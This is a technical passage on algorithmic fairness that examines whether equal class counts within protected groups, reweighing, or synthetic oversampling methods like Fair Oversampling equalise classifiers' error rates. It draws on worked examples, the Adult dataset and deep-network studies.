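In another experiment, Dablain and colleagues made the data more unbalanced by randomly removing members of the protected group, shrinking it by a factor of up to 2 on German Credit, 4 on COMPAS and 10 on Adult. They trained a support vector machine each time. Fair Oversampling stayed near the top in balanced accuracy. It also did well on Fair Utility, their own metric, which multiplies balanced accuracy by one minus the average of the absolute gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. However, when the imbalance was strong, these gaps were less stable than under the other methods.

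Dablain and colleagues suspect that the other methods only looked stable because their classifiers increasingly favoured the larger class. This defence is reasonable, because a classifier that labels nobody positive is useless but still satisfies equalised odds, since its true and false positive rates are zero in every group. Most of the other methods did find fewer of the positives as the imbalance grew. On the two smaller datasets, reweighing eventually produced classifiers that put everybody in one class, so the experiment used milder imbalance there.

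The defence doesn't explain why Fair Oversampling itself became less fair. The method equalises the classes within each group however scarce the original records are, so if equal numbers were sufficient, removing records should have made little difference. But removing records leaves fewer real people to base the synthetic examples on, so classes with equal numbers of rows can contain very unequal amounts of information. If removing nine-tenths of the high-earning women leaves 177 of them, matching the number of low-earning women takes 14,246 synthetic examples. That is 80 for each real high-earning woman, compared with 7 in the full dataset.

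A second complication arises if the removal affects only high-earning women. Their shortfall would exceed the men's even with half of them remaining, so the method would switch to blurring the women. The imbalance, the number of real records and the blurred group would then all change together.

Some of the instability may also be measurement noise. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) studied fairness measures independently of any dataset or classifier. They generated all 553 million ways in which a classifier could get 56 people in two groups and two classes right or wrong, and treated each as equally likely. Equal opportunity was more sensitive to class imbalance than equality of accuracy, partly because a true positive rate uses only a group's positives. If the test data on Adult also contained only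 177 high-earning women, the sampling error in their true positive rate would rise from about 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points. A less stable gap is therefore weak evidence against Fair Oversampling in particular, but it does not support the idea that equal numbers are enough.

### The 2024 revision

In their preprint, Dablain and colleagues called unfairness and class imbalance "two sides of the same coin". In the 2024 journal version, they treat the two as separate problems and no longer explain fairness by equal numbers. They say that equal class numbers improve accuracy, while blurring the protected feature improves fairness. They argue that their method, by mixing records from men and women, makes sex less useful to the classifier and forces it to rely on other features.

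This change is based on new evidence about the weights of the logistic regression models, not on new measurements of error rates. Dablain and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each weight over the five rounds of cross-validation. With Fair Oversampling, almost every weight grew, but the weight on gender shrank. The error-rate results for Fair Oversampling are identical in the two versions, although the journal version adds a competing method and leaves out the experiment with fairness-aware algorithms.

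A smaller weight on gender is consistent with the blurring explanation, but other results are hard to reconcile with it. SMOTE chooses neighbours without regard to group, so it can blur both sexes, while Fair Oversampling blurs only one. If blurring were enough, SMOTE should have reduced the average odds difference on Adult, but it rose from 0.189 to 0.309. At the least, blurring can't make up for the wider gap in base rates that SMOTE creates.

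The preprint's analysis of feature importance, which used support vector machines, also raises a problem. Feature importance changed little on COMPAS, although the average odds difference there fell from 0.202 to 0.013.

A small weight on gender also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Other features, such as marital status, can carry much of the same information, and their weights grew.

### Why balance alone can shrink the weight on gender

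The weight on gender depends on how strongly gender is associated with the class in the training data. Take a logistic regression in which sex is the only feature, coded 1 for men and 0 for women. The best-fitting weight is

weight = ln[(n(men,1)/n(men,0)) / (n(women,1)/n(women,0))],

the logarithm of the men's odds of high income divided by the women's. On Adult, the odds are 0.436 and 0.123, so the weight is ln 3.56 = 1.27. Once each sex has as many high earners as low earners, both odds are 1 and the weight is ln 1 = 0. Copying or reweighting real records gives the same result without a single blended example. Copying high earners at random, by contrast, leaves the weight at 1.27.

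Blurring on top of this has no association between sex and income left to remove. If 15% of the synthetic men had a woman as their neighbour, the average value of sex among high earners would fall from 0.612 to 0.586, while it stayed at 0.612 among low earners. The weight on sex would become slightly negative, so the model would treat being male as weak evidence of low income.

With more features, balancing still changes the weight on being male by a predictable amount. Copying the records in a cell doesn't change their other features, so among people who are alike in those features, balancing multiplies men's odds of high income by 22,732/9,918 = 2.29 and women's by 14,423/1,769 = 8.15. If a logistic model fits the data, the weight falls by ln(8.15/2.29), which is again 1.27. This brings the weight closer to zero only if it started above about 0.63, and a smaller weight ends up negative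 and further from zero than it started.

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated outcomes from a logistic model in which the other features had the same distribution in both groups, so the weight on group membership alone determined the difference in base rates. A weight of 0.7 gave base rates of 13.5% and 10%. The log of the odds ratio between the groups is 0.34, so equalising their odds by reweighing, without any synthetic data, should roughly halve the fitted weight, from 0.7 to about 0.36.

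Real data show the same dependence in the other direction. Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues, in *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation*, used records of 30,000 credit card clients, about 22% of whom defaulted. They enlarged one small set of training examples, the 154 single women with a high-school education who had defaulted, which strengthened the association between high-school education and default. They then measured each feature's importance by how much worse the model performed when that feature's values were shuffled. In logistic regression, plain duplication moved high-school education from 27th place, with an importance of −0.001, to 2nd, with 0.020, so the change didn't require interpolation. SMOTE, which interpolates between examples, produced a smaller rise, to 0.014.

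The pattern wasn't uniform, since duplication did not make being single more important in the same model. The nonlinear models that Porphirio and colleagues tested also reacted much less than most of the linear ones. This fits the idea that the number of examples affects the weights of simple parametric models. But the effect can be harmful, as most of the linear models had larger gaps between men and women after the oversampling.

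The other weights in the 2024 paper could also have grown without blurring. Interpolation makes the synthetic high earners less varied than the real ones, which can make the classes look easier to separate and so lead to larger weights.

### An ablation that would separate the explanations

An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient of a method to find out what that ingredient contributes. Fair Oversampling, as the text describes it, equalises the classes within each group and also blurs one of the groups. Two more training sets would separate these effects:

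| Training set | Classes equal within each group | Neighbours from the other group | Expected result if balance is the cause | Expected result if blurring is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | No | No | Unfair | Unfair |
| Synthetic examples made within each cell | Yes | No | Fair | Unfair |
| Original cell counts, with some high-earning men replaced by blends | No | Yes | Unfair | Fair |
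| Fair Oversampling as the text describes it | Yes | Yes | Fair | Fair |

With the sign corrected, the preprint's pseudocode would produce the second row, so running both published versions of the algorithm would complete half of the ablation. The experiment should report error rates as well as the weight on gender, because balance and blurring can both reduce that weight. To distinguish equal numbers from equal ratios, it would also need a training set in which both sexes have the same base rate but high earners remain scarce, as they do after reweighing.

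The nearest existing test is in *Fair Oversampling Technique using Heterogeneous Clusters* (2023), which compares several oversampling methods on five datasets with three kinds of classifier. One of these methods is the balancing step of Fair-SMOTE, which equalises all cells and interpolates only within them. The paper's new method also equalises the cells, but blends each chosen record with one from another group or from the other class. On the Adult dataset, groups combine sex and race, so there are eight cells instead of four.

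Making the cells equal in size without any blending reduced the equalised-odds gap in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and classifier. With logistic regression on Adult, the gap was 0.137 on the original data, 0.274 after SMOTE and 0.108 after Fair-SMOTE. With a support vector machine on Adult, however, Fair-SMOTE increased the gap from 0.153 to 0.245 even though every cell had the same number of examples, so equal numbers are not always enough.

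Blending gave a smaller gap than Fair-SMOTE in all 15 combinations. On Adult, it reduced the gap to 0.068 with logistic regression, at the same balanced accuracy of 0.81, and to 0.137 with the support vector machine. The way synthetic examples are made therefore affects the gap even when the cell counts are equal. But blending also combines examples across classes and uses a different interpolation formula, so the improvement can't be attributed to mixing groups alone.

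## How gradient descent weights groups

Gradient descent fits a model in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. The number of examples in a cell only partly determines the cell's pull on the parameters. In every fully fitted model, the pulls of the cells offset each other, whether or not the cells have equal numbers of examples.

### The loss depends on shares

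Let n_c be the number of examples in cell c, N the total, and L_c(θ) the mean loss over the cell's examples when the model has parameters θ. Sorting the examples by cell gives

L(θ) = Σ (n_c/N) × L_c(θ),

and the gradient is the same weighted sum:

∇L(θ) = Σ (n_c/N) × ∇L_c(θ).

In the Adult dataset, the weights n_c/N are 46.5% for low-earning men, 29.5% for low-earning women, 20.3% for high-earning men and 3.6% for high-earning women. Multiplying every count by ten also multiplies N by ten, so the loss, the gradient and the best-fitting parameters stay the same. If a program sums the losses instead of averaging them, its gradient becomes ten times as large, so it takes longer steps towards the same solution.

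The loss therefore depends on the cells' shares of the data, and these shares determine the ratios between the cells, and vice versa. Balancing numbers but not ratios isn't possible with this loss, so the practical question is which ratios to equalise.

### Where absolute numbers still matter

Absolute numbers affect the fit in two other ways. The first is through estimation error. L_c is an average over a sample, so it is noisier when the cell has few real examples, and copying those examples doesn't reduce the noise.

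The other is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that much standard software adds by default. A common form is (λ/2)w² for each weight w. If the software adds a fixed penalty to the sum of the losses, ten times as much data makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to the losses.

Take a logistic regression with one feature, which is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the rest. Suppose 75% of the examples with +1 are positive, and 25% of those with −1. The best weight w for n examples solves

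n × (σ(w) − 0.75) + λw = 0, where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

Without a penalty, w is ln 3 = 1.10. With λ = 1, w is 0.68 for 8 examples, 1.03 for 80 and 1.09 for 800.

This can create a difference between groups. Suppose a model has a separate weight on a feature for each sex, the true pattern is the same for both, and the data contain 80 men and 8 women. The weight is 1.03 for men but only 0.68 for women, so the model makes less use of the evidence about women. With 800 men and 80 women, the weights are 1.09 and 1.03. Most of the difference disappears, although there are still ten men for every woman.

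In this case, counts matter independently of ratios, which is the strongest support the algebra gives the hypothesis. But the women needed only enough examples, which could be fewer than the men had, and a smaller λ would have had the same effect as adding examples.

### Equal shares, unequal pull

In logistic regression, the gradient of one example's loss is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability, y the true class and x the features. Each cell contributes its share of the data times the average of (p − y)x over its examples. Balancing sets the cell's share, but not its residuals p − y or its features.

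Before training, when all the weights are zero, p is 0.5 for everyone and all residuals have the same size, but they soon diverge. Suppose every cell has a 25% share and the model gives high-earning men an average probability of 0.8 and high-earning women 0.5. The average residuals then have sizes 0.2 and 0.5, so the women's cell contributes 2.5 times as much to the gradient for the model's intercept. This inequality is useful here because it pushes the model to correct its worse predictions.

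When training reaches a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the cells' pulls add up to zero whatever the counts are. Consider a model on Adult that has only an intercept and predicts 23.9% for everybody. Each of the 11,687 high earners pulls the intercept up with a strength of 0.761, for a total of about 8,890. Each of the 37,155 low earners pulls it down with a strength of 0.239, also for a total of about 8,890. The pulls cancel even though there are 3.2 low earners per high earner, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the model classifies everybody as a low earner.

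Men pull this model up by a net 2,105 and women pull it down by the same amount, so the pulls cancel overall but not within each sex. Adding sex as a feature makes them cancel within each sex as well, again without any balancing. Balancing changes the parameter values at which the pulls cancel, but those values may or may not give equal error rates.

The features matter because examples with larger values pull harder. Take a linear regression with one feature and no intercept. If θ_a and θ_b are the best slopes for two groups, and s_a and s_b are the averages of the squared feature, the best joint slope is

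θ = (n_a s_a θ_a + n_b s_b θ_b) / (n_a s_a + n_b s_b).

Suppose groups a and b have 500 examples each, with slopes of 2 and 1 and average squared inputs of 4 and 1. The joint slope is 1.8, much closer to group a's. Group b would need four times as many examples as group a to bring the joint slope to the midpoint of 1.5.

### How far a minority moves the solution

Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, extended this calculation to many features. Let θ̂₁ be the solution for the majority alone, θ̂₀ the solution for the minority alone and θ̂ the solution for all the data. They proved that

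‖θ̂ − θ̂₁‖ ≤ 2 × ρmax(n₀S₀)/ρmin(n₁S₁) × (1 + ‖θ̂₁ − θ̂₀‖).

S₀ and S₁ are matrices of the average squares and products of the features in the minority and the majority. The fraction is the ratio of minority to majority size, n₀/n₁, times a ratio of variability. This second ratio divides the minority's variability in the direction where its features vary most by the majority's variability in the direction where its features vary least. When the fraction is small, fitting all the data gives nearly the same model as fitting the majority alone.

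The bound is loose. In the example with 500 people per group, treating group b as the minority gives a limit of 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1, while the actual distance is 0.2. The bound is also uninformative when the majority hardly varies in some direction, because the fraction can then be large even for a tiny minority. For instance, if a feature is almost always zero for men, the women largely determine its weight, however few of them there are.

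Bachoc and colleagues also studied how long training takes to start accounting for a minority group. Under their assumptions, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss almost everywhere. The exceptions are small regions around the solutions for the majority alone, so reducing one group's loss typically conflicts with reducing the other's only late in training.

They tested this on CIFAR-2, a set of small photographs of cars and trucks, after reducing the cars to about 3% of the images. They trained a neural network on trucks alone and then continued on all the images. The network took 469 epochs (passes through the data) on average to leave the majority solution and settle at the joint one, although the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the parameters. The minority here is a class, not a protected group, and the network had seen only one label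 before the cars were added. The 469-epoch figure is also hard to interpret because the stopping rule, as printed, already holds at the first step.

Bachoc and colleagues' experiment on the Adult dataset is closer to the fairness problem. They treated high-earning women as the minority and everyone else as the majority. After overall training accuracy reached 90%, accuracy on high-earning women took another 4.2 times as many epochs to reach the same level. In a ten-class image task with one class cut to 1% of its size, the extra time ranged from 1.5 times for the largest network to 4.5 times for the smallest. They recommend larger networks and longer training. However, they measured these delays by training accuracy, which a network can raise by memorising the examples.

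### Equalising gradients instead of counts

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness via Group Contribution Matching*, directly measured the groups' relative contributions to the gradient. For each class and each parameter, they divided the size of one group's total gradient by the size of the other's, and averaged the ratios over all parameters. A score of 1 is meant to indicate equal contributions.

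A network was trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a face had the label "attractive". An average batch contained 51 attractive faces of one sex and 16 of the other, and the score for that class was 3.0. Oversampling until all four combinations of sex and label had 32 images per batch reduced the score to about 1.5 in both classes. The sum of the absolute gaps between the sexes in true and false positive rates fell from 0.480 to 0.049.

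On the Adult dataset, the same procedure made fairness worse. When the cells were equal in size, the sum of the gaps rose from 0.096 to 0.140, and the contribution score rose among high earners and fell among low earners. Li and colleagues concluded that equalising the numbers does not equalise contributions, and that unequal contributions cause unfairness.

The score of 1.5 on CelebA is weak evidence for this, because an average of ratios tends to exceed 1 even when neither group dominates. If half the parameters have a ratio of 2 and the other half a ratio of ½, the average is 1.25. Two random halves of the same group would also score above 1.

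Group Contribution Matching adds a penalty to the loss when the two groups' gradients within a class differ in size. One version also encourages larger gradients for the group that the model currently predicts less confidently. On Adult, this version reduced the sum of the gaps to 0.033, compared with 0.140 for oversampling alone. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks positives above negatives, fell slightly, from 0.762 to 0.751. With the penalty set to zero, the results match those of oversampling, so the cells were apparently the same size in both cases. Classifiers trained on equal counts can therefore differ greatly in fairness.

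Part of the method's success is close to true by definition, because equal gradients for the final-layer constants are less a cause of equal error rates than another way to describe them. The gradient for the constant in a network's final layer is the residual, p − y. Making its average size equal for men and women among actual high earners means giving both sexes the same average predicted probability, which is close to giving them the same true positive rate. Matching the gradients of these constants alone reduced the sum of the gaps to 0.070.

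### Whether the model has to be parametric

Dablain and colleagues limited their hypothesis to parametric models, which suggests that other learners respond to numbers differently. They do, but not in the way the hypothesis needs:

| Learner | Effect of copying one record | Effect of copying every record ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without a penalty | The record pulls harder on weights that all groups share | None |
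| Support vector machine with a fixed penalty | None if the record is on the correct side and outside the margin; otherwise it can pull harder | The penalty becomes relatively weaker |
| Decision tree | Class proportions change in the branches that contain the record, which can alter splits and predictions | None, unless the tree has a minimum number of examples per leaf |
| Five nearest neighbours | The record can take two of the five votes | All five votes go to copies of the nearest record |

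Of the four methods, nearest neighbour, the standard non-parametric example, is the most sensitive to absolute numbers. Logistic regression, the standard parametric example, is the least sensitive. A support vector machine is less predictable than either, because only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the solution, so doubling a cell that is far from the boundary on the correct side changes nothing.

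Whether the groups share parameters matters more than whether the model is parametric. A decision tree that splits on sex at the top makes separate predictions for men and women, so adding men to their branch doesn't change the predictions for women. A logistic regression with separate weights for each sex behaves the same way, although it is parametric.

Sharing parameters creates a conflict only if the groups need different parameter values. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights on the examples determine where. A more flexible model could follow the curve everywhere, which can weaken the effect of the weights. In large neural networks, this flexibility can remove most of the effect.

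### Why weights fade on separable data

Training data are separable if the model can classify every example correctly. Large neural networks can usually do this, even when some labels are wrong. Logistic loss is still above zero at that point and keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so training continues to push the scores further apart.

The smallest example has two points. A positive at x = 1 has a weight of 10, and a negative at x = −1 has a weight of 1. The model's score is wx + b, and it labels a point positive if the score is above zero. The weighted loss is

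10 ln(1 + e^(−(w + b))) + ln(1 + e^(−(w − b))).

Let t be the number of steps times the step size. Once the model classifies both points confidently, gradient descent gives the positive a score of about ln(20t) and the negative a score of about −ln(2t). b is half the difference between the sizes of these scores, which is ½ ln 10 = 1.15, and w is the average of the sizes, which grows without limit. The score is zero at the boundary, −b/w, which is at −0.18 when t is 100, −0.10 when t is 10,000 and −0.07 when t is a million.

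With equal weights, the boundary would be at 0 from the start. The weight of 10 gives the positive example a constant advantage in a score that keeps growing, so the advantage matters less and less. In the limit, the boundary is halfway between the points, whatever the weights are. This is the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. It depends on where the examples are, not on how many copies of each the data contains.

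In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used the general version of this result, which is that on separable data, weighted and unweighted logistic regression both converge to the maximum-margin classifier as the penalty on the model's weights shrinks to zero. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal theory of how the effect of weighting fades in deep networks. But the result describes a limit, and the two-point example approaches it very slowly. Training that stops early or penalises large model weights never reaches it, so group weights can still matter a great deal in practice.

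### Why discarding keeps its effect

Deleting examples can move the maximum-margin boundary by removing the examples nearest to it. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 negatives from a bell curve centred on 0 and 10 positives from one centred on 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest negative is typically at about 3.24 and the lowest positive at about 4.46. The boundary is halfway between them, at 3.85, where it misclassifies 1.6% of new positives but only 0.006% of new negatives.

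Giving each positive a weight of 100 doesn't change this limit. But if only 10 negatives remain, the highest negative is typically at 1.54 and the boundary moves to 3.00, where both error rates are about 0.13%. The larger class had pushed the boundary towards the smaller one because a large sample contains more extreme examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that for distributions with heavy tails, where extremes are more common, cutting all the cells to the same size lowers a support vector machine's error in its worst cell.

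Sagawa and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on memorisation. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men have the label "blond". A network can predict hair colour partly from gender and memorise the exceptions, or it can learn to recognise blond hair and memorise the images where that fails. Training tends to favour the solution that needs less memorising, which is the one that uses gender, because few images break the gender pattern. Discarding most of the images that fit the pattern removes this advantage, whereas giving the exceptions more weight doesn't change how many the network must memorise.

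The number of examples therefore does affect these networks, but by changing how hard one way of fitting the data is relative to another. In simulations, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had higher error in the worst-performing cell when 90% of the data fitted the misleading pattern, but lower error when half did.

### Experiments with deep networks

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with loss weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of test images that a network labelled "dog". Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the networks could still fit every example. Deleting part of one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo the change.

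A penalty on the model's squared parameters restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The effect also faded slowly. For BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, the predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights that have no effect in the limit of long training can therefore still affect a classifier trained for an ordinary number of epochs.

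Later researchers measured the error rate in each cell and usually reported the highest. This is a useful guide to equalised odds, because if no cell has an error rate above 15%, true and false positive rates can't differ between groups by more than 15 percentage points.

On CelebA's hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of a network while weighting all cells equally. The smallest network had a worst-cell test error of 25.6%, while the largest networks, which fitted all the training data, had errors of over 60% on their worst cells. When they instead discarded images until all cells were the same size, a large network had a worst-cell error of 15.1%, using only 3.4% of the data. This large network's average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's 11.3%.

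Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, showed how much this contrast depends on regularisation. They compared methods on four image and text datasets, first choosing the best settings for each method and then allowing only a weak penalty and no early stopping. Average accuracy in the worst cell was:

| | Best settings | Weak regularisation |
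|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighting to equal cells | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Discarding to equal cells | 78.8% | 77.3% |

With good settings, reweighting and discarding are about equally effective. With weak regularisation, reweighting's advantage over no balancing shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3, while discarding's grows from 5.3 to 13.2. Early stopping makes the two methods more alike. Idrissi and colleagues, who reweighted by drawing scarce examples more often, calculated that their best CelebA model had seen only 44% of the majority's images when training stopped.

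Discarding has to target the right imbalance. In the same experiments, discarding only until the classes were equal gave a worst-cell accuracy of 69.6%, lower than with no balancing. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to small cells inside the larger class. In a dataset of bird photographs, the larger class is land birds, and only 184 of them appear against water. Equalising the classes cuts that cell to about 56, which lowers worst-cell accuracy. On CelebA, the scarce cell is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so equalising the classes keeps all 1,387 of them. Their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, which improves worst-cell accuracy.

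LaBonte and colleagues also found that weighting or oversampling the smaller class could fail in long training runs. On CelebA and a dataset of online comments, accuracy in the worst cell rose at first, then collapsed to about the level without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting, since the network trains repeatedly on the few examples in the scarcest cell. On two of the three datasets, it worked better to discard part of the larger class and then oversample the smaller class to make up the remaining difference.

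Even when the classes were equal in size, the smaller group within each class nearly always had more variable features in the network's last hidden layer. In linear regression, a group with more variable features has more influence on the fit. But more influence evidently doesn't ensure fewer errors, since the classes with the greatest difference in variability between groups mostly also had the largest gaps in accuracy. Some of the difference in variability may be a statistical artefact, because small samples tend to overstate variance in the direction where it is largest.

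These results qualify the advice of Bachoc and colleagues to train larger networks for longer. Sagawa and colleagues' largest networks classified every blond man in the training data correctly but misclassified most new ones. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, larger pretrained models generally improved worst-cell test accuracy, but only with a suitable class-balancing method. Longer training helps a scarce cell while the network is still learning patterns that apply to new people, but it can do harm once the network is mostly memorising.

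### Alternatives to fixed weights

*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues, 2021) presents a change to the loss that keeps its effect on separable data. It multiplies an example's score inside the loss by a factor Δ, instead of multiplying the loss by a weight. With a factor of ½, the positive in the two-point example needs twice the score to give the same loss. Training then moves the boundary to −1/3, twice as far from the positive as from the negative, and it stays there with further training. Setting a different Δ for each group adjusts the boundary's distance from each group in the same way.

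At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the same factor halves the positive example's gradient, so the example that ends up with the larger margin starts with the smaller gradient. Kini and colleagues combined Δ with other adjustments to compensate for this slow start. Since Δ still leads to the larger margin, fair treatment does not require equal gradients throughout training.

Checking fairness on the training data doesn't solve the problem either. A network that classifies every training example correctly satisfies equalised odds there, no matter how it treats new people. *FIFA* (2022) reports a milder case on CelebA. A network trained under a fairness constraint had a violation of 6.7% on the training data and 20.3% on the test data. Requiring larger margins for cells with fewer examples reduced the test figure to 2.8%.

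*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) adjusts the weights during training according to the model's current errors. Every example starts with the same weight. After each step, the method raises the weights of groups that the current model disadvantages and lowers those of groups that it favours. Maheshwari and Perrot proved that a fair model sometimes requires negative weights, which reward the model for errors on some examples. A cell can't contain fewer than zero examples, so in those cases no choice of cell counts can produce a fair model.

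## Why equal class numbers within groups can equalise error rates

Fair Oversampling gave men and women similar error rates on the Adult dataset, although the training data still had 1.58 men for every woman. Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. The best possible classifier uses a group's base rate as evidence about each of its members. Balancing the classes within each group removes this evidence, and the classifier then has the same error rates for both groups if the features meet one condition.

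### Base rates as evidence

For a person in group g with features x, Bayes' rule states that

P(Y = 1 | x, g) / P(Y = 0 | x, g) = [P(x | Y = 1, g) / P(x | Y = 0, g)] × [p/(1 − p)],

where p is the base rate of group g. The left side is the person's posterior odds, meaning the odds of being positive given everything the classifier knows. The fraction in the first pair of square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common these features are among the group's positives than among its negatives. The group's base-rate odds are p/(1 − p).

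With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier labels a person positive when the posterior odds exceed 1, which happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p. On Adult, this threshold is 2.29 for men and 8.15 for women, so a woman needs a likelihood ratio 3.56 times as high as a man's to be labelled a high earner. If high earners of both sexes have similar records, the classifier misses a larger share of the women. For the same reason, it wrongly labels a smaller share of low-earning women as high earners.

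Balancing the classes within each group sets the base-rate odds to 1 in both groups. Copying, discarding or reweighting records at random within a cell doesn't change the distribution of features, so the likelihood ratios stay the same. The best classifier for the balanced data therefore predicts the positive class for anyone with a likelihood ratio above 1, whichever group they are in. Suppose the features also have the same distribution in both groups within each class, so that high-earning men and women have the same mix of records, and so do low-earning men and women. Then the same share of positives in each group has a likelihood ratio above 1, and likewise for negatives, so this classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly.

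This argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups or on the odds being 1. If both groups have base-rate odds of r, everybody needs a likelihood ratio above 1/r to be classified as positive, and the error rates match again. Ratio balance is therefore enough to equalise the error rates, and equal class numbers within groups are the special case r = 1.

### A worked example

This example has two groups of equal size and a single feature x. In both groups, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for positives and on −1 for negatives. The base rate is 0.5 in group a and 0.2 in group b.

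The likelihood ratio is e^(2x), so the best classifier that knows the group labels a person positive when x exceeds ½ ln((1 − p)/p). This cutoff is 0 in group a and 0.69 in group b. The true positive rate is the share of the positives' bell curve above the cutoff, and the false positive rate is the share of the negatives' curve above it. Each cell of the table gives the value for group a, then for group b:

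| Training data | Base rate | Cutoff on x | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.50, 0.20 | 0, 0.69 | 0.84, 0.62 | 0.16, 0.05 |
| Class-total balance, by copying positives | 0.65, 0.32 | −0.31, 0.38 | 0.90, 0.73 | 0.24, 0.08 |
| Ratio balance at the overall base rate | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Within-group class balance | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.16, 0.16 |

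Equalising the class totals moves both cutoffs down by 0.31 and leaves them 0.69 apart, because it multiplies the odds in both groups by the same factor. The gap in true positive rate shrinks from 0.22 to 0.17, but the gap in false positive rate grows from 0.11 to 0.16. Changing only the group sizes would not change the untreated row, because it alters neither group's base rate. Full count balance gives the same result as within-group class balance.

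Achieving equalised odds lowers accuracy. In the original population, the untreated classifier is right for 86.5% of people, the one trained on a common base rate of 0.35 for 85.2%, and the one trained on equal classes for 84.1%. No cutoff shared by both groups can be more than 85.2% accurate, because 0.35 is the population's base rate. Training on equal classes does give the highest balanced accuracy, 0.84 against 0.83.

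The gap in the untreated row doesn't come from poor fitting, since that classifier is the most accurate one possible. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They measured how far a group's average score, among people of one class, lies from the average for everyone in that class. This distance is at least

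C × Q − (a term that shrinks as the model's loss approaches the best achievable),

where Q measures how much base rates vary between groups and C how hard the outcome is to predict. If base rates differ and the outcome is uncertain, an untreated model can't become nearly optimal without violating equalised odds. More data or a better learning algorithm would make the violation harder to avoid.

### Features that reveal the group

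In the worked example, deleting the group column would have worked as well as ratio balance. A classifier that sees only x must use the same cutoff for everyone, and the best cutoff is 0.31, which gives rates of 0.76 and 0.10 in both groups. Balancing becomes useful when other features reveal the group, as they usually do.

A feature such as a shopping habit might match a person's group 90% of the time, whatever their class. A classifier given x and the habit, but not the group, uses the habit as evidence about the base rate. The true positive rates become 0.81 and 0.67, and the false positive rates 0.14 and 0.06, so about 60% of the group column's effect on both gaps remains even without that column.

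Ratio balance makes the habit worthless as evidence. Call the habit h. In data where group and class are independent, the probability of seeing x, h and class y together is

P(y) × P(x | y) × Σ P(g) × P(h | g),

where the sum runs over the groups. The sum is the same for both classes, so it cancels when one divides the probability for y = 1 by the probability for y = 0. The posterior odds then depend only on x, which has the same distribution in both groups given the class.

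Schrouff and colleagues prove a version of this for features of any kind, provided the features can be split into two parts. The first part, like x, depends on the group only through the class. The second, like the habit, is unrelated to both the class and the first part among people of the same group.

Schrouff and colleagues created a task that meets this condition from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A network had to tell digits below 5 from the others. The top of each image contained red or blue noise, and this colour was the group. In the training data, 95% of the low digits but only 10% of the high ones were red. The researchers then used test images in which colour and digit were unrelated. For each class, they measured the absolute gap between the network's mean outputs for red and blue images, and they averaged these gaps. Joint balancing reduced the average gap from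 0.539 to 0.018 and raised accuracy on the same images from 71.7% to 88.0%.

The balanced network also no longer represented colour in a usable form. A simple classifier that predicted colour from the network's internal signals was right 99.6% of the time before balancing and 48.6% afterwards, no better than guessing. The two colours and the two classes were about equally common from the start, so joint balancing also made all four combinations of colour and class equal in size. The experiment therefore confirms that balancing works under these conditions, but it can't separate the effect of equal ratios from that of equal counts. On CelebA's photographs, which weren't designed to meet the condition, balancing only reduced the gap from 0.243 to 0.125.

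The condition is most plausible when the class causes the features, as a disease causes what a doctor sees on a scan. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) proved that, in this setting, the most accurate classifier for data in which group and class are independent satisfies equalised odds, while the most accurate classifier for the original data generally doesn't. They consider pneumonia on chest X-rays a reasonable example, because the disease looks much the same in men and women. Heart conditions on an electrocardiogram are a poor example if the groups are children and adults, because the same condition looks different in each.

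Makar and D'Amour also sampled X-rays so that about 79% of the women but under 5% of the men in the training data had pneumonia. An ordinary network learned to use sex as a shortcut. It ranked patients better than the alternatives on test data with the same association, but got worse quickly as the association weakened or reversed. Their method combined the weights from reweighing with a penalty on differences between the sexes in the network's internal signals. It did worse than the ordinary network on test data that resembled the training data, and better on the data that differed most from it. Because the method also used the penalty, this improvement can't be credited to the weights alone.

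### Returning to the original base rates

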